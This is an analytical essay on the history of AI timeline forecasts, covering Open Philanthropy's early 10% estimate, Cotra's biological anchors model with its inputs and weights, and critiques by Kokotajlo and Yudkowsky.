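The two groups' predictions are 18 years apart, and about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. But the groups are small, and the predictions span at least 12 years. The colleague who sorted people into categories probably already knew some of their dates.

Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considered three explanations for the gap between AGI researchers' forecasts and those of others. People building AGI may be overoptimistic about their own projects, they may know something others don't, or optimists may be more likely to enter the field. She found it hard to believe that the last played no part, but all three would produce similar data, so she couldn't say how much of the gap each explained.

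A second filter affects which forecasts get published. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a post for a LessWrong reading group, observed that people rarely bother "writing books about how exciting things are not going to happen for a while". To check this, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates, by as much as 23 years, and the rest roughly matched. AI Impacts estimated the typical difference at around a decade, so a reader might shift a published forecast like Moravec's later by about that much.

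Forecasts made before 2000 complicate the idea that transhumanists were unusually hasty. The seven in the database from AI researchers, most of them very early, have a median predicted date of 1988, while the eight from futurists have a median of 2031.

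## What Open Philanthropy believed before it had a model, 2015–2019

Open Philanthropy began studying AI timelines closely in 2015, five years before Cotra's report, and started from the work of people it already knew. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI until that year, reviewed the existing forecasts in a report that Coefficient Giving hosts. He wrote that he skipped a literature search because he had followed this small field since 2011 and knew where to find most of the best recent work. He relied heavily on AI Impacts, which had built on MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Kurzweil and Moravec.

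Karnofsky had come to the subject through the same network. He recalled that in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, people from what later became effective altruism told him about AI risk and Yudkowsky's views (Karnofsky 2016). He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he had since changed his mind "fairly dramatically" about the importance of AI risk and about the promise of effective altruists and their ideas. The quality of their arguments may have won his trust, or he may have trusted them first and accepted the arguments as a result.

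### Karnofsky's 10%

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also give at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%. He also wrote that very high uncertainty was the only defensible position.

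His definition of transformative AI was broad. AI would qualify if it could do all the work of scientists in developing a technology as important as those of the Industrial Revolution, or if it could do most of the world's existing full-time jobs. AI surveillance or weapons would also count if they were powerful enough to cause a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Because any one of these would be enough, the definition raised the probability that transformative AI would arrive by any given date.

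Karnofsky gave surveys of experts little weight. In the most useful one he knew, Vincent Müller and Bostrom had asked leading AI researchers when a machine would be able to do most human jobs. The median answer for a 10% chance was 2024, and the mean was 2034. But he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff. Their dates might be too early because they were unusually enthusiastic about AI, or too late because they had overlooked how fast money and researchers were entering the field. He gave even less weight to comparisons between computers and the brain. Affordable computers might already match a brain's processing power, but he could infer little from this about what AI would be able to do.

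He relied most on three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. All three were early in their careers, and he warned that they were not a representative sample of researchers. Over several months they listed the "core open problems" in AI, meaning important kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. Three other early-career researchers joined them for a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices and then helped refine the list.

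The list did not look especially long. Many of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky took the group's combined opinion to be at least a 10% chance within 20 years, though he granted that they might have missed many problems.

He worried that enthusiasm had biased the surveys, but his advisers were more strongly selected than the survey respondents. They had chosen to work on AI, and they were also his friends from a movement whose members had introduced him to AI risk. He said he had no access to discussions of this depth with anyone else. He had also tried out his conclusions on a significant number of other researchers, and few seemed to find his view clearly unreasonable, but those conversations were confidential and often short.

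Readers could check very little of this. The list was unpublished, and Karnofsky said his view rested on so many undocumented conversations that he could not expect to convince outsiders. Readers had to rely on the judgment of the people involved, so it matters who those people were.

He said that a longer and more varied list of problems would have lowered his estimate, as would lower odds from the advisers. He also said he would have thought about the question quite differently if surveys had put the 10% date much later, or if computers had clearly been several decades from matching the brain. He wrote this when he already knew the results, so it is weaker evidence of an open mind than a test set in advance. But he gave another dramatic technology lower odds, putting the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less.

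### What depended on the number

Karnofsky wrote that without the 10%, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but with a lower priority. In a companion post, Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he saw "much room for debate" in the decision and called it a risk worth taking. The following year, Dewey, the programme officer in charge of the area, told an audience that the area took up a lot of senior staff time (*Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, 2017).

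Cotra later confirmed that the organisation had been acting on this belief. In a 2021 interview with Filan, she said that before her report, a plausible story for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was "what we were interim betting on". Staff had suspected that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was at least 10%, and she wrote the report partly to find out whether there was a good case for this.

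She also said that if she had found no plausible story for AI within 30 years, Open Philanthropy would have talked much less about AI and cared more about slow projects, such as working with high-school students or trying to influence political parties. She called the question "decision relevant and persuasion relevant", because without a good case for early AI the organisation would have found it harder to persuade others.

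Open Philanthropy therefore had a stake in the model's result. A 3% chance by 2036 would have undercut a priority it had already committed money and staff to, while 15% would have supported it. The median mattered less, so any pressure on the model should show up mainly in the probability it gave to early dates. Cotra gave her account after finishing the report, but Karnofsky's post independently confirms that the organisation held the 10% figure in 2016 and that its priorities depended on it.

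### Whether the field expected AI any later

A survey of machine-learning researchers opened three days before Karnofsky's post. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Most were asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

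Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also gives the simple median answers from people who were asked for the number of years until each probability:

| Question | Method | Years until a 10% chance | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | Averaged curves | 9 | 45 |
| Every task | Median answer | 15 | 40 |
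| Every occupation | Averaged curves | 20 | 122 |
| Every occupation | Median answer | 50 | 90 |

Other respondents gave a median probability of 10% that AI would be able to do every task within 20 years, the same as Karnofsky's minimum. Their median was 0.01% that it would be able to carry out every occupation by then. The 2023 survey found the same kind of gap.

Judged by the question about tasks, Open Philanthropy did not expect AI sooner than the field did. A straight line between the 10% and 50% points on the averaged curves gives a probability of about 22% within 20 years. Transformative AI is also an easier target than a machine that beats people at everything, so the same researchers should have expected it sooner. Judged by the question about occupations, Karnofsky seems to have expected AI much sooner than the typical respondent. Even this comparison is loose, because he required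 AI to do most jobs, while the survey asked about all of them. His figure was also a minimum, so his best guess may have been higher.

Researchers' forecasts also varied with where they had been undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of AI doing every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Karnofsky's timeline may therefore have seemed shorter to the American researchers around him than it would have to the field as a whole.

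A few years later, Karnofsky's median was close to the survey's. In 2021, he gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060. When AI Impacts repeated the survey, Grace (2022) reported a combined 50% date of 2059 for the question about tasks, compared with 2061 in 2016. She noted that leaving out the question about occupations biased this result.

The survey was not independent of Open Philanthropy's circle. Grace and her four co-authors worked at AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute and Yale. They thanked Bostrom for inspiring the work and acknowledged support from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

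The organisers invited everyone who had published at the two conferences, which left them little room to influence the result through their choice of respondents, and the invitation did not mention the subject. People who didn't reply had more citations and longer careers on average, but neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates that respondents gave. The organisers also did two things that people trying to make AI look close would have had little reason to do. They made their definition of human-level AI stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, which should have moved the dates later, and they put the 120-year figure for jobs in the paper's abstract.

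### Yudkowsky and the people who remember it differently

Yudkowsky wrote in his 2025 post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, that he believed Open Philanthropy had expected AI in 30 years or more and had allocated its money accordingly. He recalled its staff telling him in person that views like Cotra's would determine MIRI's chances of a grant. He asked for evidence that anyone with a shorter median timeline had controlled substantial funding before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

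The replies about what staff privately thought are recollections written at least three years after the period he asked about. By then, rapid progress had made an early belief in short timelines look wise.

Karnofsky said his 2021 forecast broadly described what he had thought for several years. He could have sympathised with someone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 40–50%, but not with someone who put it below 10%. He remembered spending significant time between 2016 and 2022 on what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years. By late 2025 his median had moved to about 2031.

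Another commenter said that many staff had median timelines under 30 years, and that most of the organisation's AI safety money went to work aimed at earlier or more dangerous scenarios than Yudkowsky described. The commenter cited Karnofsky's 2016 post, which shows that the possibility of AI within 20 years affected the organisation's priorities but includes no staff medians or breakdown of grants. The commenter acknowledged having backed up only some of these claims.

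A researcher who had worked at CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed with Yudkowsky that Open Philanthropy's median AI timeline around 2020 was roughly 30 years. But the researcher thought this had made little difference to grants for technical research, because almost everyone prefers to work on scenarios where advanced AI arrives early, since they have more influence in those.

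A funder can have a long median timeline and still have good reason to focus on early AI. Suppose it thinks there is a 25% chance of AI within 20 years, and that a grant would do four times as much good in that case as in a later one. The early scenario then accounts for 0.25 × 4 = 1 unit of expected benefit, and the later ones for 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The funder should aim most grants at early AI even though its median is more than 20 years away.

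Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will go down within a week, while someone else is trying to get the passengers into lifeboats. He also thought grantees knew what their funder wanted to hear, and cited a later essay contest in which, he said, all the prize money went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. The former CHAI researcher remembered Open Philanthropy trying to avoid this influence. One staff member had refused to share their own views with the researcher, so that grantees would not adapt to them. The researcher accepted that some grantees might have conformed anyway.

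If Yudkowsky is right about the incentives, they pushed researchers toward later dates, which is the reverse of the usual complaint about this community.

### Taylor's charge of a scam

In her July 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made the usual complaint that people faced pressure to claim short timelines whether or not the evidence supported them. In a passage that Griffes (2019) quoted on the effective altruism forum, she describes a fear that "Others", such as DeepMind or China, will build AGI soon and won't make it safe, so "We" must build it first and discuss strategy privately to avoid giving the others the wrong ideas. Taylor thought this argument had little empirical support and served as a moral claim to resources.

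One reader objected to calling honest reasoning with an unconscious bias a "scam". They agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about AI, but said that most of the people they knew who argued for short timelines worked at non-profits, and that many of the people Taylor criticised were AI professors. If other people are too optimistic, that is also no reason to believe the opposite. Another complaint was that the essay gave readers too little evidence to change their minds. Taylor replied that most of the essay was about the pressures themselves. Showing that such pressures exist can at most justify giving a claim less weight.

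Some of the record matches her description of secrecy. Karnofsky's evidence was mostly private, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post remembered a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI. The commenter recalled that the hosts took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared others would conclude that AI was important without also concluding that it was dangerous. People who wanted to profit from claiming that AI was close would more likely have done so in public. But keeping the claim private also meant that sceptics could not find its mistakes.

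## How the biological anchors model works and where judgment entered it, 2020

Karnofsky's 2016 estimate rested mostly on private conversations. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gave Open Philanthropy an argument about transformative AI (TAI) that outsiders could examine in detail. Cotra released the report as a draft, along with the code and spreadsheets, and said in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that its estimates were "very much in flux".

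A note at the top of the report says that it "emerged from discussions" with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, but that the project later broadened considerably and the conclusions are Cotra's own. The note doesn't say who first thought of the framework. Karnofsky had also relied on Amodei for his 10% estimate in 2016. Because the earlier estimate and the model used to test it had an adviser in common, the model is weaker as independent confirmation than it would be if strangers had proposed it.

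### Why she compared AI with biology

Cotra asked in which year a developer could afford enough computation to train a transformative model, a single AI model that would transform the economy if people ran copies of it everywhere. She used that year as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI. She told Filan that the real date could be earlier if several specialised systems changed the economy first, or later if developers had the computers but lacked the data or simulated environments to train on.

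She could have extrapolated from what AI systems had already learned to do, but she objected that people can't agree on how to measure this. She had heard some say that AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs and so was 1,000 years away, and others say that machines could already see, hear and use language, so only a few years of work remained. She thought the comparison with biology narrowed her own uncertainty to between 10 and 80 years.

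### The brain, and a model ten times its size

The first input is the brain's speed, which Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated. According to *Biological Anchors*, he concluded that the brain probably performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, partly because most experts gave figures in that range. Cotra used a central value of 10¹⁵. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. Synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so activity inside a neuron matters little unless it requires more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse firing.

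Cotra told Filan that most people who objected to this figure thought the brain was too mysterious for such a simple calculation and must do more computation than it counted. Carlsmith had considered many possible sources of extra computation and found most of them implausible. His range includes Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶, so on this input Open Philanthropy stayed close to the older forecasters.

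Cotra then had to decide how a transformative model would compare with a brain. She allowed about one order of magnitude for possible gaps in the model's abilities. On the other hand, engineers often do worse than evolution. Cameras are bulkier than eyes and cost more to make. Solar panels turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves, but they are far more expensive to manufacture. Cotra cites a brief comparison by Christiano, which found human technology typically one to three orders of magnitude worse in energy use and three to five worse in manufacturing cost.

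After weighing these against each other, she settled on a model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times as much as the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that amount of data is three or four words.

### From the size of a model to the cost of training it

Three of Cotra's six anchors assume that developers will train this model much as they trained neural networks in 2020. The computation is then a product of three things:

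training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second, and H is the number of subjective seconds in one data point. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The last term, K·P^α, is the number of data points needed to train the model. Cotra estimated K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8 from theory and existing models. With that value of α, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points.

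She tried the formula on a system that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She guessed that this would take a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. It would need about 65 billion data points. If each were an hour of play, training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that comes to $200 million, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

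Cotra estimated that the transformative model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, based on the usual ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. By the same formula, a model of that size would need about 650 trillion data points.

### How long a data point lasts

Cotra called the length of a data point the effective horizon length, and it was her largest source of uncertainty. A language model gets feedback immediately after predicting each word. A program playing StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game before it gets any feedback. In evolution, feedback comes after an animal's lifetime, when it has reproduced or failed to.

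She thought every value from one second to several years was plausible, and divided the range into three parts:

- **Short:** 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a median of 32 seconds.
- **Medium:** 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a median of nearly nine hours.
- **Long:** 12 days to 32 years, with a median of about a year.

The case for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading, yet the model was much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution had presumably selected for that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years, so developers might need data points of similar length.

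She also listed ways around this. Human overseers could reward behaviour that usually has benefits later, as parents do when they praise children for brushing their teeth. Developers could train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Skills learned on short tasks might also carry over to long ones.

Cotra initially leaned toward the view that long horizons would account for most of the training computation. "After reflecting and discussing more", she became very uncertain and ended up giving the medium range the most weight. Several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation, which favours the short range. This is the clearest sign in the report that other people's opinions affected an input, and the change made the forecast earlier. Cotra doesn't name these researchers or say whether they already expected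 AI soon, and they may simply have had good arguments.

### The other three anchors

The lifetime anchor adds up the computation a person's brain does as they grow up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, because AI systems were already training on far more experience than a person gets, and because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects that a model would have to learn.

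The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized model and the long horizon but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grew into large brains, and developers might find a similar shortcut. Cotra was sceptical because nobody built networks like that. A mouse's genome is also about the same size as a human's, so if genome size determined the cost of training, a system that learned new video games like a person should have cost only two or three million dollars to train, and somebody would probably have built one.

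The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm that performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second. She multiplies that rate by 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time and by about 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Developers could probably use less computation than this, for instance by using smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness. Cotra left the figure alone, partly to keep the report simple. She had probably left out some of evolution's computation, and she called ignoring the improvements "an easy fudge" to make up for that. She also judged the figure partly by where its result would fall, since lowering it much would have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which seemed odd for a hypothesis about inefficient training.

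### The weights

Each anchor gives a wide probability distribution, and Cotra combined the distributions by weighting them:

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 80% |
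| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| More than any anchor predicts | none given | 10% | 100% |

She told Filan that choosing the weights was "definitely the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". Almost all the criticism she had received was about the weights. Some people thought the lifetime anchor was right, and others thought that no approach using less computation than evolution would work.

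Cotra set the weights partly by starting with the anchor that required the most computation and working down. She put the chance that evolution's computation or less would be enough at 90%, because AI systems had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution had needed. She then put the chance that the long-horizon anchor's computation or less would be enough at 80%, which left 10% for the evolution anchor. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in the remaining 10% of cases, where even evolution's computation would not be enough.

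Cotra made one further adjustment, which raised the lifetime median in the table from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, with about 10²³ FLOP for around $1 million. If that much computation were enough for transformative AI, Cotra reasoned, some company would already have built it. She set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ to zero and reduced the probabilities between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions toward the upper end. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changed the other anchors.

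### When someone can afford it

The model calculates how much computation developers can afford each year by multiplying the money they will spend by the FLOP they get per dollar. The forecast date is the first year in which that amount reaches the training requirement.

Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report gives Cotra's values for the three trends involved:

- **Hardware:** The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, and stops falling after it has dropped by a factor of a million.
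- **Algorithms:** The training requirement halves every two to three years, down to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- **Spending:** After a rapid rise up to 2025, the cost of the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Cotra based this limit on projects such as the Manhattan Project.

A simplified case with illustrative values shows how these trends produce a date. Suppose a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that amount doubles every 2.5 years. Suppose also that the requirement starts at 10³⁴ FLOP and halves every 2.5 years, while the budget stays at $100 billion.

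In 2020 the budget buys 10¹¹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁸ FLOP, which is a millionth of what is needed, or about 20 doublings short. Cheaper hardware provides one doubling every 2.5 years and better algorithms provide another, so closing the gap takes 25 years, until 2045.

At this pace, each extra order of magnitude in the compute requirement delays the date by a little over four years. The short-horizon median gives 2032, the medium-horizon median 2047 and the long-horizon median about 2062. A budget of $100 billion could already have met the lifetime median in 2020. The simplified case gives 2074 for the evolution anchor, but in the full model that anchor doesn't reach a 50% chance until about 2090, according to *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*. By then hardware and algorithms have reached their assumed limits, and only economic growth still raises the budget.

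In the full model, Cotra used a probability distribution for the computation required but a single figure for the computation available in each year. The forecast therefore leaves out uncertainty about budgets and chip prices. If developers spent ten times as much as she expected in some year, the simplified date would move about four years earlier.

Epoch AI reports that the model gave a 10% chance by 2031, 47% by 2050 and about 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Her timelines were therefore short in the weak sense but not in the strong one. She moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges the original forecast about twenty years too late.

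### The choices and their directions

The table compares Cotra's choices with alternatives that someone might reasonably have preferred in 2020. Each figure in years comes from changing only that input in the simplified case.

| Choice | What Cotra chose | Alternative | Effect of her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's computation | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's range | About 15 years earlier |
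| Brain's computation | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 10¹³, the bottom of his range | About 15 years later |
| Size of the model | Ten times the brain | The same as the brain | 7 or 8 years later |
| Horizon length | Most weight on the medium range | A horizon of about a year | Up to 15 years earlier |
| Lifetime anchor | A thousandfold increase and a 5% weight | A smaller increase or a larger weight | Later, mainly by lowering the near-term odds |
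| Requirements already affordable in 2020 | Reduced or removed | Left in | Later, mainly by lowering the near-term odds |
| Evolution anchor | No credit for improving on nature | Some credit | Slightly later |
| Chance that every anchor is too low | 10% | 25% | Earlier |
| Algorithmic progress | Requirement halves every 2–3 years | Every 16 months | About 8 years later |
| Limit on spending | 1% of GDP | A tenth of that | About 4 years earlier |
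| Other obstacles | None in the calculation | Delays from data shortages or regulation | Earlier |
| Route to transformative AI | One large model | Several specialised systems | Later |

The estimate of the brain's computation has such a large effect because it enters the formula twice. A model that takes ten times the computation to run also has about ten times the parameters, so it needs more training data. Raising the estimate tenfold therefore raises the computation needed for training by almost two orders of magnitude.

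Cotra's value for algorithmic progress is harder to explain by a desire for an early date. She relied heavily on a study by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI, who found that the efficiency of image-recognition programs had improved 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, doubling about every 16 months. That rate is nearly twice as fast as the one she assumed for transformative AI, and using it would have brought the simplified date forward to 2037.

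More of these choices moved the date later than earlier, but that count is weak evidence because it depends on which alternatives are in the table and treats a 15-year shift the same as a one-year shift. The near-term odds matter more here, since Open Philanthropy's priorities depended on a chance of at least 10% by 2036. The two choices aimed most directly at those odds, the low weight on the lifetime anchor and the cut for runs that were already affordable, both reduced them.

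Neither choice undermined the organisation's figure, however. A straight line between Epoch AI's figures for 2031 and 2050 gives a probability of about 20% by 2036, twice what Karnofsky had claimed. Cotra could therefore be cautious about the lifetime anchor and still confirm the earlier belief.

She also had a reason for caution unrelated to her expectations. She later told 80,000 Hours that the smart reviewers she dealt with in 2019 and early 2020 doubted that such a radical change was at all plausible within a couple of decades, so she aimed for a "legible and somewhat conservative argument". If she chose inputs that sceptical readers would accept, their doubts made the forecast date later.

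Cotra studied some parts of the problem more closely than others. Filan asked whether the largest training runs might take decades to finish even after someone could pay for them. Cotra thought this might delay the most expensive anchors, but said she hadn't looked into it closely because "we are mostly focused on nailing the left tail", meaning the chance of an early date. A modeller who studies the early scenarios more closely than the late ones may miss obstacles that would have pushed the date back. Cotra did think the model gave too high a probability to early dates, because unforeseen bottlenecks could appear, and too low a probability to late ones, because researchers would have time to find other methods.

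### What her own checks could show

Cotra told Filan that she had checked the weights in two ways. First she gave all six anchors equal weight. The median and the probability within 30 years barely changed, but the 5-year and 10-year probabilities were "quite different". Then she kept only the three neural-network anchors, weighted them equally, and again got a similar result. She said she would have been nervous if equal weights had given a very different answer.

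The median could hardly have moved far in either check, because both spread the weight fairly evenly around the medium-horizon anchor. With her weights, the running total passes 50% in the middle of that anchor. If the six anchors share the same 90% equally, each gets 15%, and the total still passes 50% within the medium-horizon anchor, though nearer its start. With only the neural-network anchors, the medium-horizon one is in the middle by construction.

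Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5%, whereas equal weights would have given it 15%. This lower weight made very early AI look less likely.

Neither check tested the view of someone who doubts most of the anchors at once. Cotra wrote that she could see how someone would give a chance of about one-third that the long-horizon anchor or something requiring less compute would work. She had given it 80%. If a sceptic used one-third and shrank the weights of the five anchors requiring the least compute in proportion, the chance by 2050 would fall from 47% to about 20%, because these anchors supply nearly all the probability before then. The chance by 2036 would fall from about 20% to about 8%, or slightly more with the evolution anchor's small early contribution. The median would move to the end of the century or beyond.

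Cotra published "conservative" and "aggressive" forecasts alongside her best guess, and the spreadsheet let readers enter their own weights. Changing the weights to reflect a single judgment, which she considered understandable but didn't share, lowers the chance of transformative AI by 2036 to around the 10% that Open Philanthropy had been betting on. A sceptic could have made this change in a few minutes.

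## Critics who said biological anchors put the date too late, 2020–2022

Some of the people who knew Cotra's report best thought its date was too late, and a few told her so before she released it. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she wrote that some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were fairly confident that her probabilities were too low, partly because they gave more weight to the anchors requiring the least computation. Cotra kept her own weights and treated the results as a rough central estimate, so she resisted at least some pressure toward an earlier date.

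### A trillion times more computing power

Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted Cotra's method but argued for a much earlier date. He thought her report was the best thing written about AI timelines, and that everyone should derive their forecasts from some version of her model. After months with the report and its spreadsheet, he concluded that most of his disagreements barely affected the date, except the one about how much computation a transformative model would need.

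Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, turned this disagreement into a thought experiment. If all computers had become 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) faster in 2016, how likely is it that somebody would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020? AlphaStar and GPT-3 each took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so similar projects could have used 10³⁵. The answer therefore amounts to the probability that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough with 2020 algorithms, which is roughly 50% under Cotra's distribution. Kokotajlo said 90%, and he would have said 99% if he hadn't allowed for unknown problems and other people's judgment.

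He described five projects that might succeed with that much computation:

- OmegaStar is AlphaStar enlarged to the size of a human brain. It trains on each of the 30,000 games in the Steam online store for as long as AlphaStar trained on StarCraft, and then on text, images and video.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters. Many copies work together like a bureaucracy, dividing up tasks and combining the results.
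- Crystal Nights reruns evolution a million times more cheaply than Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP, by starting with large-brained animals and selecting directly for intelligence.
- Skunkworks invents technology by testing huge numbers of designs in detailed simulations.
- Neuromorph simulates a scanned brain for a year, filling the gaps in the scan with plausible guesses, and repeats this with variations ten billion times.

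The five projects could fail for the same reason, so the chance of all five failing could be higher than the 1% that would follow if each had an independent 60% chance of success. After talking to people who were less confident, Kokotajlo put about a 20% chance on the possibility that language models would stop improving with size within the next six orders of magnitude. He thought that would probably rule out both Amp(GPT-7) and OmegaStar.

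Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI alignment, objected to Neuromorph. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a small version of the same search would cost about $3, yet he knew of nobody who had produced a working simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron individually. He still gave Neuromorph, the project he considered least promising, more than a 50% chance. Shah also had a broader doubt. He thought engineers seldom do much better than evolution, so matching the brain with current technology might well take more than 10³⁵ FLOP.

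Kokotajlo also polled his readers. He had expected many answers between 10% and 50%, but at first everybody agreed with him. He didn't find anyone who put the chance below 80% until later conversations. This looks like the selection effect that Narayanan and Kapoor suspected, since a poll attached to a post about short timelines mostly reaches people interested in the subject.

### From 90% to 2030

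*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* includes a calculation for readers who think there is an 80% chance that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough to train transformative AI. Cotra put that chance at 50%. Raising it to 80% multiplies the probability of every smaller requirement by 1.6. The year by which Cotra gave a 30% chance of transformative AI then has a 48% chance, which puts the median a little after 2040. Kokotajlo called this conservative, partly because it leaves an implausible drop in probability just above 10³⁵ FLOP.

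His own 90% makes the multiplier 1.8. This raises the chance by 2036 from about 20% to 36%, but the chance by 2031 is still only 18%. To get a median of 2030, he needed to put much of the probability far below 10³⁵ FLOP, or assume that the money would arrive sooner. One commenter objected that he had designed his five projects for 10³⁵ FLOP, so they gave no reason to expect success with far less.

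Kokotajlo did expect spending to grow faster than Cotra forecast. He told another commenter that transformative AI would arrive by 2030 if six extra orders of magnitude of compute were enough with 2020's ideas, and probably even if it took eight. The simplified model used earlier, in which chip prices and training requirements both halve every 2.5 years, shows how much this depends on spending. Six extra orders, or 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, would cost about $4 billion in 2030, which Cotra's forecast of $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years, would cover. Eight orders would cost about $400 billion. Cotra expected spending to take decades to reach a trillion dollars, while Kokotajlo thought it might get there by 2030.

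### Yudkowsky's case against the method

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected biological anchors altogether. The essay is a fictional dialogue that begins with Moravec in 1988. Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph for the first but almost no information about the other two, so his forecast could fail even if the graph was perfect.

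Yudkowsky compares this to a law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if everyone knew the law was true, no one could predict the date of destruction without knowing the current minimum.

Yudkowsky's attack on Cotra's model relies on a second comparison, quoted in *Biological Anchors*. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. They know much less about how either turns computation into intelligence. Yudkowsky says "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock", meaning that this ignorance is no reason to expect brains and chips to need the same amount of computation.

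Moravec's forecast is weaker evidence against biological anchors than the dialogue suggests. Yudkowsky uses Moravec's date for supercomputers matching the brain, around 2010, and they reached that speed in 2008 without producing AGI. But Moravec based his own forecast on when a $1,000 computer would match the brain. He put that at 2030, which was still in the future when Yudkowsky wrote.

He also disputed Cotra's assumption that better algorithms steadily reduce the computation required. He argued that if the requirement halves every two to three years, researchers using 2006 methods should have been able to match any 2021 AI system with about 50 times the computation. He thought this was plainly false because modern deep learning had barely begun in 2006. In his view, progress had come from new kinds of methods, which can't be predicted from a smooth trend.

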